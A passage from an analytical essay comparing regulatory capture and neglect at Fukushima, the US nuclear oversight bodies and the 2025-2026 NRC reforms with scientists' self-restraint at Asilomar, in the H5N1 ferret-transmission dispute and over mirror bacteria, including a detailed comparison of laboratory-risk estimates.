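New guidelines that year led NISA to ask companies to recheck their plants against earthquakes and tsunamis. TEPCO's engineers thought they would have to take the 2002 warning into account, and a subsidiary produced the 15.7-metre estimate. In June 2008 they presented it to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. A sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars) and take about four years to build. On 31 July, Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question and to use the society's existing method in the meantime. One of the engineers later testified that he had expected Muto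 to approve protective work and that the decision disheartened him.

NISA heard about the 9-metre estimate in September 2009, after a government geologist asked at an official review why TEPCO was ignoring the tsunami of 869. NISA did not order any protection. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011.

Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, flooding it to about 15 metres above sea level. Three cores melted, and roughly 160,000 people left their homes. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the strain of evacuation and displacement.

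### The finding of collusion and the reforms

In July 2012, a commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the Fukushima accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the companies knew far more than their regulators and used this advantage to delay or weaken new rules. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane gave a similar account and mentioned "self-inspections" in which TEPCO overlooked safety problems.

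Japan's record before 2011 comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because the industry had pressed for lenient treatment and regulators had repeatedly given it. In the early 1990s, a Japanese safety panel considering whether plants should be able to withstand a long loss of power asked the power companies to draft the reasons for leaving the rule unchanged. After an engineer reported in 2000 that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, officials gave his name to the company.

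NISA also had few specialists of its own, and the law did not clearly let it force existing plants to meet new standards. It requested rechecks rather than ordering them, which is one reason TEPCO could take years over them.

Parliament replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the economy ministry. The new body can apply current standards to old plants, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 it rejected the owner's request to restart the Tsuruga 2 reactor because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

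### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO and the government could have foreseen the tsunami, partly because they were answering different legal questions.

Residents sued the government for failing to use its powers over TEPCO, and lower courts reached different conclusions. In June 2022, the Supreme Court rejected their claims by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that a wall designed around the 2008 estimate would not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction, so it did not need to decide whether officials should have foreseen the danger. The dissenting judge thought the government should have acted on the 2002 warning, and that TEPCO could also have made its buildings watertight.

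A month later, in a suit by TEPCO's shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, then nearly $100 billion. It found the 2002 warning reliable enough to require action and thought waterproofing would probably have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned this judgment in June 2025. It held that the warning had not given the executives strong enough grounds to foresee the tsunami and order the plant to shut down.

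Tokyo's prosecutors twice decided not to charge TEPCO's executives, but a panel of citizens overruled them in 2015. The following year, court-appointed lawyers charged three former executives, including Muto, with negligence that led to the deaths of hospital patients during the evacuation. The trial court acquitted them in 2019, and an appeal court agreed in 2023. The third defendant had died by March 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and a colleague.

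The acquittals and the 2025 shareholder ruling are serious evidence that the danger was not obvious. But shutting down a large power station is so expensive that only a high probability of disaster justifies it, while a much lower probability is enough to justify a watertight door, which costs much less.

### Whether it was neglect

TEPCO's executives had reason to doubt the 2002 warning. The body that issued it later rated its confidence in the estimate as fairly low, and the government's disaster planners had not adopted it for the coast off Fukushima.

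Suppose an executive in 2008 gave the warning only a 10% chance of being right. The warning's 6% chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year, so he should still have put the chance of such an earthquake at roughly 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the American benchmark for core damage from all causes. Not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant, but he could have learned from the 2006 study how serious a flood would be. His doubts could justify waiting to build a wall, but they were a poor reason to leave the generators unprotected in the meantime, especially as the owner of the Tokai Daini plant, farther south, had been raising a wall around its seawater pumps. That wall was almost complete when the tsunami arrived, and it helped keep two of the plant's three emergency generators running.

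TEPCO's reform group conceded in October 2012 that the company could have prepared better. TEPCO had feared that new precautions would make the public doubt the safety of operating plants and would encourage lawsuits. Given this motive and the lack of interim precautions, neglect explains TEPCO's conduct between 2008 and 2011 better than disagreement does. NISA failed partly because it lacked capacity. But by 2009 it knew of a 9-metre tsunami estimate and knew that the seawater pumps stood only 4 metres above the sea, and it could at least have pressed TEPCO to protect them.

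### Inspection by rival companies

American nuclear companies set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial power reactor in the United States is a member.

About every two years, an INPO team of around 20 people, including staff from other companies, spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches operators and maintenance crews and compares them with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and privately gives the grade to the company's chief executive. At an annual closed meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose own businesses would suffer if it had an accident. The companies' jointly owned insurer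 requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

For years, the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but this peer pressure had little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's directors that senior management was responsible, and the company's two top executives left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees concluded that INPO was effective partly because everyone knew the NRC could step in.

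Companies had several reasons to accept this scrutiny. The public and politicians do not distinguish carefully between operators, so an accident at one company could harm the others. Verma and Williams quote a common industry saying, "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". The companies also expected much stricter government regulation if they did nothing. Most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could show one another their problems without losing business, and they could often recover the costs from customers.

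Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but its effect is hard to isolate because the NRC was also demanding better training and equipment, and no comparable group of American reactors operated without INPO.

Keeping INPO's reports secret encourages plant staff to talk frankly to inspectors, because what they say might otherwise become evidence in a lawsuit. But it also prevents residents, investors and outside researchers from checking whether INPO's grades are accurate, and people living near a plant with a poor grade may never find out about it. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because the companies had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

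### How two layers of oversight missed Davis-Besse

Both layers failed at Davis-Besse, where acid ate through the steel of the reactor lid. In August 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks at a similar plant, the NRC asked operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect their lids by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

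There had been warning signs inside the plant for years. Airborne rust and boric acid clogged filters so fast that workers sometimes had to change them every other day. A photograph from 2000 showed reddish deposits running down the lid, but staff did not fully clean the lid or find out what was under the deposits. FirstEnergy then gave the NRC misleading information about earlier inspections, for which it later paid a $5.45 million civil penalty and $28 million to settle a criminal case.

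FirstEnergy neglected the risk in the strict sense, since it already had the evidence. The NRC's case is mixed, because it could not weigh facts that FirstEnergy had concealed, but its own inspectors had also failed to follow up signs of corrosion. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that a wish to reduce FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the delay, and that staff had in effect required proof of danger before closing a plant. The NRC's chairman rejected this and said the decision had been based on safety. A single concession, even a bad one, does not meet the standard for capture, which requires a pattern.

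INPO's teams had visited the plant during the same years without getting the problem fixed. INPO keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders could not compare them with what workers found in 2002. That comparison would have been an unusually good test of INPO's inspections. INPO and the NRC were also less independent of each other than they appeared, because both relied heavily on what the plant's staff chose to record and show them.

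### The case that the NRC is too cautious

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, requiring the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) explains that the order enforces the deadlines by limiting the fees the agency can collect. Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American nuclear operator, complained at the signing that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

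Some evidence supports the complaint about delay. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece defending the changes, points out that the NRC had grown to about 4,000 people by 2010 and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. In 2026, with about 2,500 staff, it approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months. The comparison is rough because the two reviews covered different designs and stages of licensing, but it suggests that more staff alone would not have sped up the earlier review.

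Critics also object to the rules on routine radiation. For about 50 years, the NRC has required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limit. ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, in which every dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes a review by Idaho National Laboratory researchers, who found that studies had generally not shown harm from doses below 10,000 millirems when people received them slowly. The limit for the public is 100 millirems a year, and people living within a few miles of a plant receive about 0.1 millirem.

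The linear model itself implies that the present risk is tiny. A commonly used figure is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per 100,000 millirems. If 100,000 people each received 0.1 millirem a year, the expected toll would be one death every 200 years. If they all received the legal maximum, it would be five deaths a year. The effect of dropping ALARA therefore depends on how far doses would rise within the limit.

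In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) with more specific requirements, while keeping the dose limits. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that companies would lose an incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. The industry's trade association told KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that companies would continue to reduce doses. They have some reason to, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

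The NRC did not accept everything the White House suggested. The order asked it to consider fixed limits below which radiation would count as safe, but the agency concluded that the science did not support them and kept the linear model, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

Relaxing the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) could be reasonable, but that would not justify spending less time checking reactor lids for corrosion. An agency could easily be too strict about routine doses, which inspectors can measure every year, and at the same time too lenient about the risk of a meltdown.

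### Independence from the White House and from developers

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, lists several legal protections that supported the NRC's independence: a bar on presidents dismissing commissioners without cause, a limit on how many commissioners may belong to one party, and an exemption from White House review of new rules. Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, after Hanson had spoken in favour of the agency's independence. The NRC now drafts its rules out of public view and submits them to White House review.

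In the summer of 2025, Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined the government through Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, told Energy Department officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* found the remark in records of the meeting. The NRC's decision to keep the linear model suggests that his expectation was at least partly wrong.

One openly stated reason for the changes is to power AI data centres. Nieh told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the country urgently needed more energy for AI data centres and industrial growth. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that AI companies have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider established safety principles. They also see a conflict of interest when these companies invest in the firms that will build their reactors. Supporters of the changes can answer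 that electricity has benefits and that delay may leave people burning more fossil fuel.

This evidence fits political control better than capture by the industry. An elected president ordered the changes publicly, and voters can hold him responsible for them. The case for capture would be stronger with evidence that particular developers had obtained decisions the NRC's experts thought unsafe. Political control can still leave the agency less able to refuse what developers ask for.

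The old conflict of missions is also partly returning. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 led the NRC to add enabling nuclear technology to its mission. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reports that another of Trump's orders lets the Energy and Defense Departments approve reactors on federal land, including for AI data centres, without a direct role for the NRC. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work, so one department again both promotes nuclear power and approves these reactors.

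Developers can now reuse data from such projects when they apply to the NRC for a commercial licence. Opponents of this rule fear that the NRC will rely on tests it cannot properly examine, some of which may be classified. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency told commenters it would still conduct independent reviews and that applicants must meet the same requirements. Nieh had said in May that the NRC would not repeat the Energy Department's fuel tests. Using another agency's data is efficient if reviewers have the expertise to find mistakes in it.

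That expertise has become scarcer. The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. The agency dismissed only four people, and nine in ten departures were resignations or retirements. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency was losing its most senior experts (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most of the people it consulted were not worried about safety, though they thought it too soon to judge whether new working methods had made up for the losses. The GAO (2026) also reported that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations it had received a year earlier.

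Nilsen reported in March that the NRC planned to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, but not the hours of inspectors based at each plant. An NRC employee told her that visiting inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. In May, the NRC (2026) described its oversight as "rebalanced" to match the industry's safety performance. A good safety record is a sensible reason to inspect less if it consists of many small measurements, such as pump failures, but a weaker reason if it consists of years without a meltdown.

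### The rules in November 2026

The executive order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish its new rules. In March, officials told a public meeting that they were on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By 1 September, the agency's schedule put more than a dozen final rules after the deadline (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

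| Change | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| New licensing route for advanced reactors, with a central role for probabilistic risk assessment | Final since March |
| Reuse of Energy and Defense Department data | Final since October |
| Shorter hearings when opponents contest a licence | Final; covers cases announced from 3 December |
| Smaller role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Published; takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |
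| Licensing of very small reactors | Proposed; final rule planned for January 2027 |
| Replacement of ALARA | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Broader changes to reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |

In 1956 the AEC withheld this same advisory committee's warning about Fermi 1. Under the new rule, the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), it will no longer automatically review licence renewals or report every three years on the NRC's safety research. The committee's chairman supports the change, and the agency can still ask for other reviews. The expected saving is about $390,000 a year, a very small gain for giving up routine outside criticism of an agency that is losing its own experts.

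The hearing rule also sets strict deadlines for decisions. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers, a restriction that would have made it harder for local groups to take part.

Carpenter's research on drug approvals suggests a way to test the new licensing deadlines. Researchers could check whether the NRC's approvals cluster just before the 18-month limit, and whether reactors approved then later need more safety corrections than others. The small reactor's 14-month review ended four months early and so shows no sign of a last-minute rush, but a single approval can't reveal a pattern.

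## Scientists restraining research in their own field

The American nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate only after companies saw at Three Mile Island what an accident could cost them. Biologists have sometimes restrained their research before any accident. This fits poorly with the neglect thesis, which implies that researchers will seldom limit work that brings them papers, grants and prizes. This section compares three cases: the pause on gene-splicing that led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, the dispute over bird flu experiments from 2011 to 2013, and the 2024 warning against creating "mirror" bacteria. They differ in who raised the alarm, what those people gave up by holding back, who made the decision and what followed.

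### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971, the cancer researcher Robert Pollack telephoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Berg also discussed the hazards that summer with about eighty biologists at a summer school in Sicily.

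In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to pause two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria a resistance that their species did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented the basic technique and had as much to gain as almost anyone from continuing the work.

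The scientists gave up less by pausing than it might seem. The pause lasted about seven months and let most gene-splicing continue, and because their rivals observed it too, no one fell behind by stopping. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, while the pause was in force. The patent and its successors eventually earned about $250 million.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They lifted part of the ban and replaced it with rules. *CRISPR as agent* describes the most important result as four levels of physical containment, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Some work would also require bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which took more than a year to develop. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now thought the restrictions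 unnecessary. On the last evening, lawyers warned the participants that injured laboratory staff could sue them, which helped win over doubters. Only a handful voted against the final statement.

The organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety. At the opening session, the biologist David Baltimore told participants that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that the press was already full of discussion about engineering people, so the organisers could hardly have overlooked it. The narrow agenda helped participants agree within four days on a subject they understood. It also meant that molecular biologists chose which dangers the meeting would consider. The participants had no way of knowing that the Soviet Union was by then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons.

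The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules compulsory for its grant-holders in 1976. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the work, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. NIH began relaxing its rules a few years later, when the feared hazards had not appeared.

Admirers present Asilomar as a model of responsible restraint. Critics, including the historian Susan Wright, argue that it let scientists define the problem as one of containment and keep legislators out. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. Berg postponed his experiment when no legislator was threatening to act, which supports the admirers' view, although the later lobbying supports the critics'. A wish to avoid legislation could explain why scientists wanted the public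 to see them regulating themselves, but not why they stopped in the first place. Avoiding legislation also had a practical drawback, because NIH's rules did not bind private companies and several of the failed bills would have.

### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo separately made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams had NIH funding and wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses could warn of a pandemic.

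The restraint began outside their field, with the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the American government. The board read both manuscripts before publication. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, its members feared that the details would help someone make a weapon. In December 2011 they recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out anything that would let others repeat the work, though the board had no power to require this.

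A month later, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. The pause ended up lasting a year. Junior researchers on short contracts may have lost a good deal, but Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the disputed studies, and no leading laboratory could overtake the others while all of them had stopped. The pause was also less spontaneous than Berg's, since it followed an official warning and weeks of bad publicity.

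In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board reversed its advice. Its members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

New evidence was one reason for the change. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and that the virus spread less readily than seasonal flu. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said the original had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal. Changing one's mind after such a correction is reasonable. But Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it did. NIH had paid for the experiments and also ran the board, so his complaint deserved an outside investigation. Even without pressure from officials,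 the board depended on information from the scientists whose work it was judging.

The Dutch government had more power. It treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology, which required a licence. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012.

During the pause, the journal *mBio* published a debate about whether the work should resume. Casadevall and Shenk urged researchers to develop safer systems that could provide comparable information. According to Infection Control Today, Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the experiments, thought that the benefits outweighed the risks but that scientists had not done enough to involve the public. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes how 22 virologists announced later that year that they wanted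 to do similar experiments on another bird flu virus, H7N9. After the year-long pause, the field was free to expand the work until the American government stopped new funding for it in October 2014.

### Two estimates of the same danger

Two months after the government's decision, Lipsitch and Inglesby set out to show that the danger could be estimated in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). American laboratories handling dangerous microbes had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models of flu gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year that one laboratory will cause a pandemic.

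To estimate deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as in past flu pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. Their original article gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected this to 20 million to 1.6 billion, and gave 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

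Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that these figures left out the precautions in his laboratory. His staff worked through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, always worked in pairs when handling animals, and were vaccinated against the virus. The table compares the inputs, using his figure of ten people with access to the laboratory.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
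|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Pandemics from one laboratory | One in 1,000 to 10,000 years | One in 33 billion years or more |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 20 million to 1.6 billion | Far fewer, but he gives no figure |

The number of deaths has little to do with the disagreement. Even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, Fouchier's highest probability would imply about one expected death every 20 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is 2,000 a year. Nearly everything depends on the chance of infection and the chance of spread, which Fouchier lowered in eight steps:

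| Fouchier's adjustment | Lowers the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counts virus infections only (none reported, treated as less than one) | 4 |
| Counts his ten workers instead of an average laboratory's 34 | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents some infections | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent others | 5 |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 |
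| Quarantine limits the worker's contacts | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |
| All eight together | About 40 million |

The two factors of 100 in Fouchier's risk estimate matter most. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued from clinical studies, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, that vaccination and drugs would reduce the virus an infected worker gives off by a factor of 5 to 8 at best. They called the factor of 10 for cabinets and training arbitrary, and Fouchier himself had described it as an assumption. They also noted that many workers in the original accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so lowering the risk again for those measures counted their benefits twice.

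The records show no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, but this is weak evidence of a low infection rate. By the same rule that applies to accident-free reactors, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, which is only slightly below the 0.2% Fouchier was trying to correct. The laboratory-years also included work on bacteria, so the upper limit for viruses is higher.

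Multiplying the factors together also assumes that the precautions fail independently. Drugs, quarantine and much of the reduction in virus all depend on somebody noticing that a worker has been exposed, so they would fail together if nobody did. If one infection in ten went unnoticed and these three precautions then did nothing, the laboratory could start a pandemic as often as once in 7 million years, with every other figure as Fouchier gave it. The risk would still be very low, but nearly 5,000 times his estimate.

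Sealed cabinets also cannot protect people elsewhere if staff unknowingly send them dangerous samples. In 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, disclosed three accidents in which its staff had sent anthrax, Ebola or H5N1 samples out of high containment by mistake. In each case, the staff believed the material was harmless or did not know what it contained. Lipsitch and Inglesby concluded that Fouchier's model could easily be wrong, which matters greatly when the probability it estimates is so low.

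Their estimate has weaknesses, some of which they listed. It may be too high, because most of these experiments take place in laboratories with better protection than the average in the records. A virus that spreads between ferrets also may not spread between people, and one that does may kill fewer than 1% of those it infects. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other biosafety levels, which makes the infection rate at level 3 look lower than it was. They left all of this for a fuller assessment.

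Each side also interpreted the ferret results to suit its case. Fouchier doubted that his virus would spread well in people, although he had made it to learn what might spread in people. He had earlier called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the ferret results could identify dangerous wild viruses, but their risk estimate still assumed a virus that would spread and kill in people. They argued that if, for example, a quarter of viruses that spread in ferrets were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by only three-quarters, while health officials using the results would target the wrong virus three times out of four. This is a fair answer if the risk is high to begin with, but it carries little weight if Fouchier's probabilities are right.

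### Whether their positions explain the gap

Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby each took the side one would expect given his position. Fouchier disclosed funding from NIH and the European Union and a patent on a method of making flu viruses. Lipsitch had campaigned against such work for two years, and Inglesby directed a centre that studies biological threats.

Self-interest explains some of Fouchier's inputs better than others. Counting ten workers instead of 34 is accurate. The factors of 10, 100 and 100 are round numbers for effects that nobody had measured, which is where a person's hopes can most easily influence the answer. Fouchier acknowledged that the number of laboratory-years was too large for level 3 alone but did not adjust for it, and all eight of the adjustments he did make lowered the risk. However, he also said that the research should restart only in laboratories with precautions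 like his, which fits an honest disagreement about probability better than indifference to the danger.

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to direct the official assessment. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which delivered its report in 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives the report's result as a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident with this type of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. If ten American laboratories did the work, the yearly chance would be 0.0002% to 0.01% for each. The top of that range would equal the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's, while the bottom would still be about 66,000 times Fouchier's figure.

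Gryphon's staff did not work on the viruses, so their answer suggests that Lipsitch and Inglesby were probably too pessimistic and Fouchier much too optimistic. NIH funded both the assessment and the experiments, which made Gryphon less independent than it could have been, but this would more likely have lowered its estimate of the risk than raised it. The estimate still depends on the quality of Gryphon's data. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) drew on their work for the firm to call for basic research on laboratory safety.

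*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's figure to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four, assuming that three-quarters of such research happens abroad. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year, or 0.6% to 25% over a 35-year career.

### What the accident records leave out

From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases, including 11 infections, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. None of the infected people died or infected anyone else. Defenders of the research can fairly cite this record. Fouchier made this kind of argument when he noted that a decade of similar experiments on other flu viruses had produced no recorded infections.

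The record elsewhere is worse. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to especially dangerous microbes between 1975 and 2016. They include the 1978 smallpox outbreak at the University of Birmingham and outbreaks of SARS, a severe lung disease, that began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The 2004 Beijing outbreak infected nine people, some of whom had never worked in the laboratory, and killed a researcher's mother. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 may be a much larger example. It closely resembled a strain from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened, and that the episode would tell us little about modern containment anyway.

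These counts are almost certainly too low. The Congressional Research Service explains that reporting rules in the United States depend on the microbe and the funder, and no single office collects all the reports. Many laboratories do not routinely test their staff's blood for signs of past infection. In most known cases, investigators could not find a direct cause, which suggests workers often do not notice their exposure. Staff who do notice may fear that they will lose their jobs or the laboratory will be closed if they report it.

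If only half of infections were recorded, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would double to 0.4% per laboratory-year, a small change compared with the factor of 40 million between their estimate and Fouchier's. Unnoticed infections weaken Fouchier's estimate far more, because many of his precautions begin only once somebody knows about the exposure. Routinely screening staff would catch infections early and show how common they are.

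The risk of an infection rises with the number of laboratories. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) calculated that if each laboratory had a 0.2% chance of an infection per year, ten laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of at least one.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and it would be far harder to make than anything biologists have engineered so far.

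In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules and might largely fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still grow, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. The scientists could not rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and killed a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

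Some of these authors had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had initially doubted that the bacteria posed a serious danger. They considered safer designs, such as bacteria that need a nutrient not found in nature, but concluded that someone else could remove such a safeguard fairly easily. They asked funders not to pay for research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and governments not to permit it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They proposed no new limits on ordinary research with mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs, or on most work to build synthetic cells.

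The argument is largely theoretical, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. British government science advisers have said that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Adamala and colleagues invited such criticism and said compelling evidence of safety would change their recommendation.

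The warning has had some effect. Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science, has said it will not support efforts to create mirror organisms. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded two grants connected with that aim. More than 150 experts discussed the danger at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and another international conference followed in Singapore on 28 September 2026. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers also issued a warning that year. In July, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommended working openly with China, because secrecy or a ban agreed only among allies could start the race it was meant to prevent.

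The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group that promotes discussion of the risks of mirror life. Participants considered whether useful work on mirror molecules could become a "slippery slope" towards mirror life (National Academies, 2026). Most of this activity has produced advice and meetings. Refusing a grant is more concrete, but it cannot stop a scientist who finds another funder.

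### Whether restraint was easy because few careers were at stake

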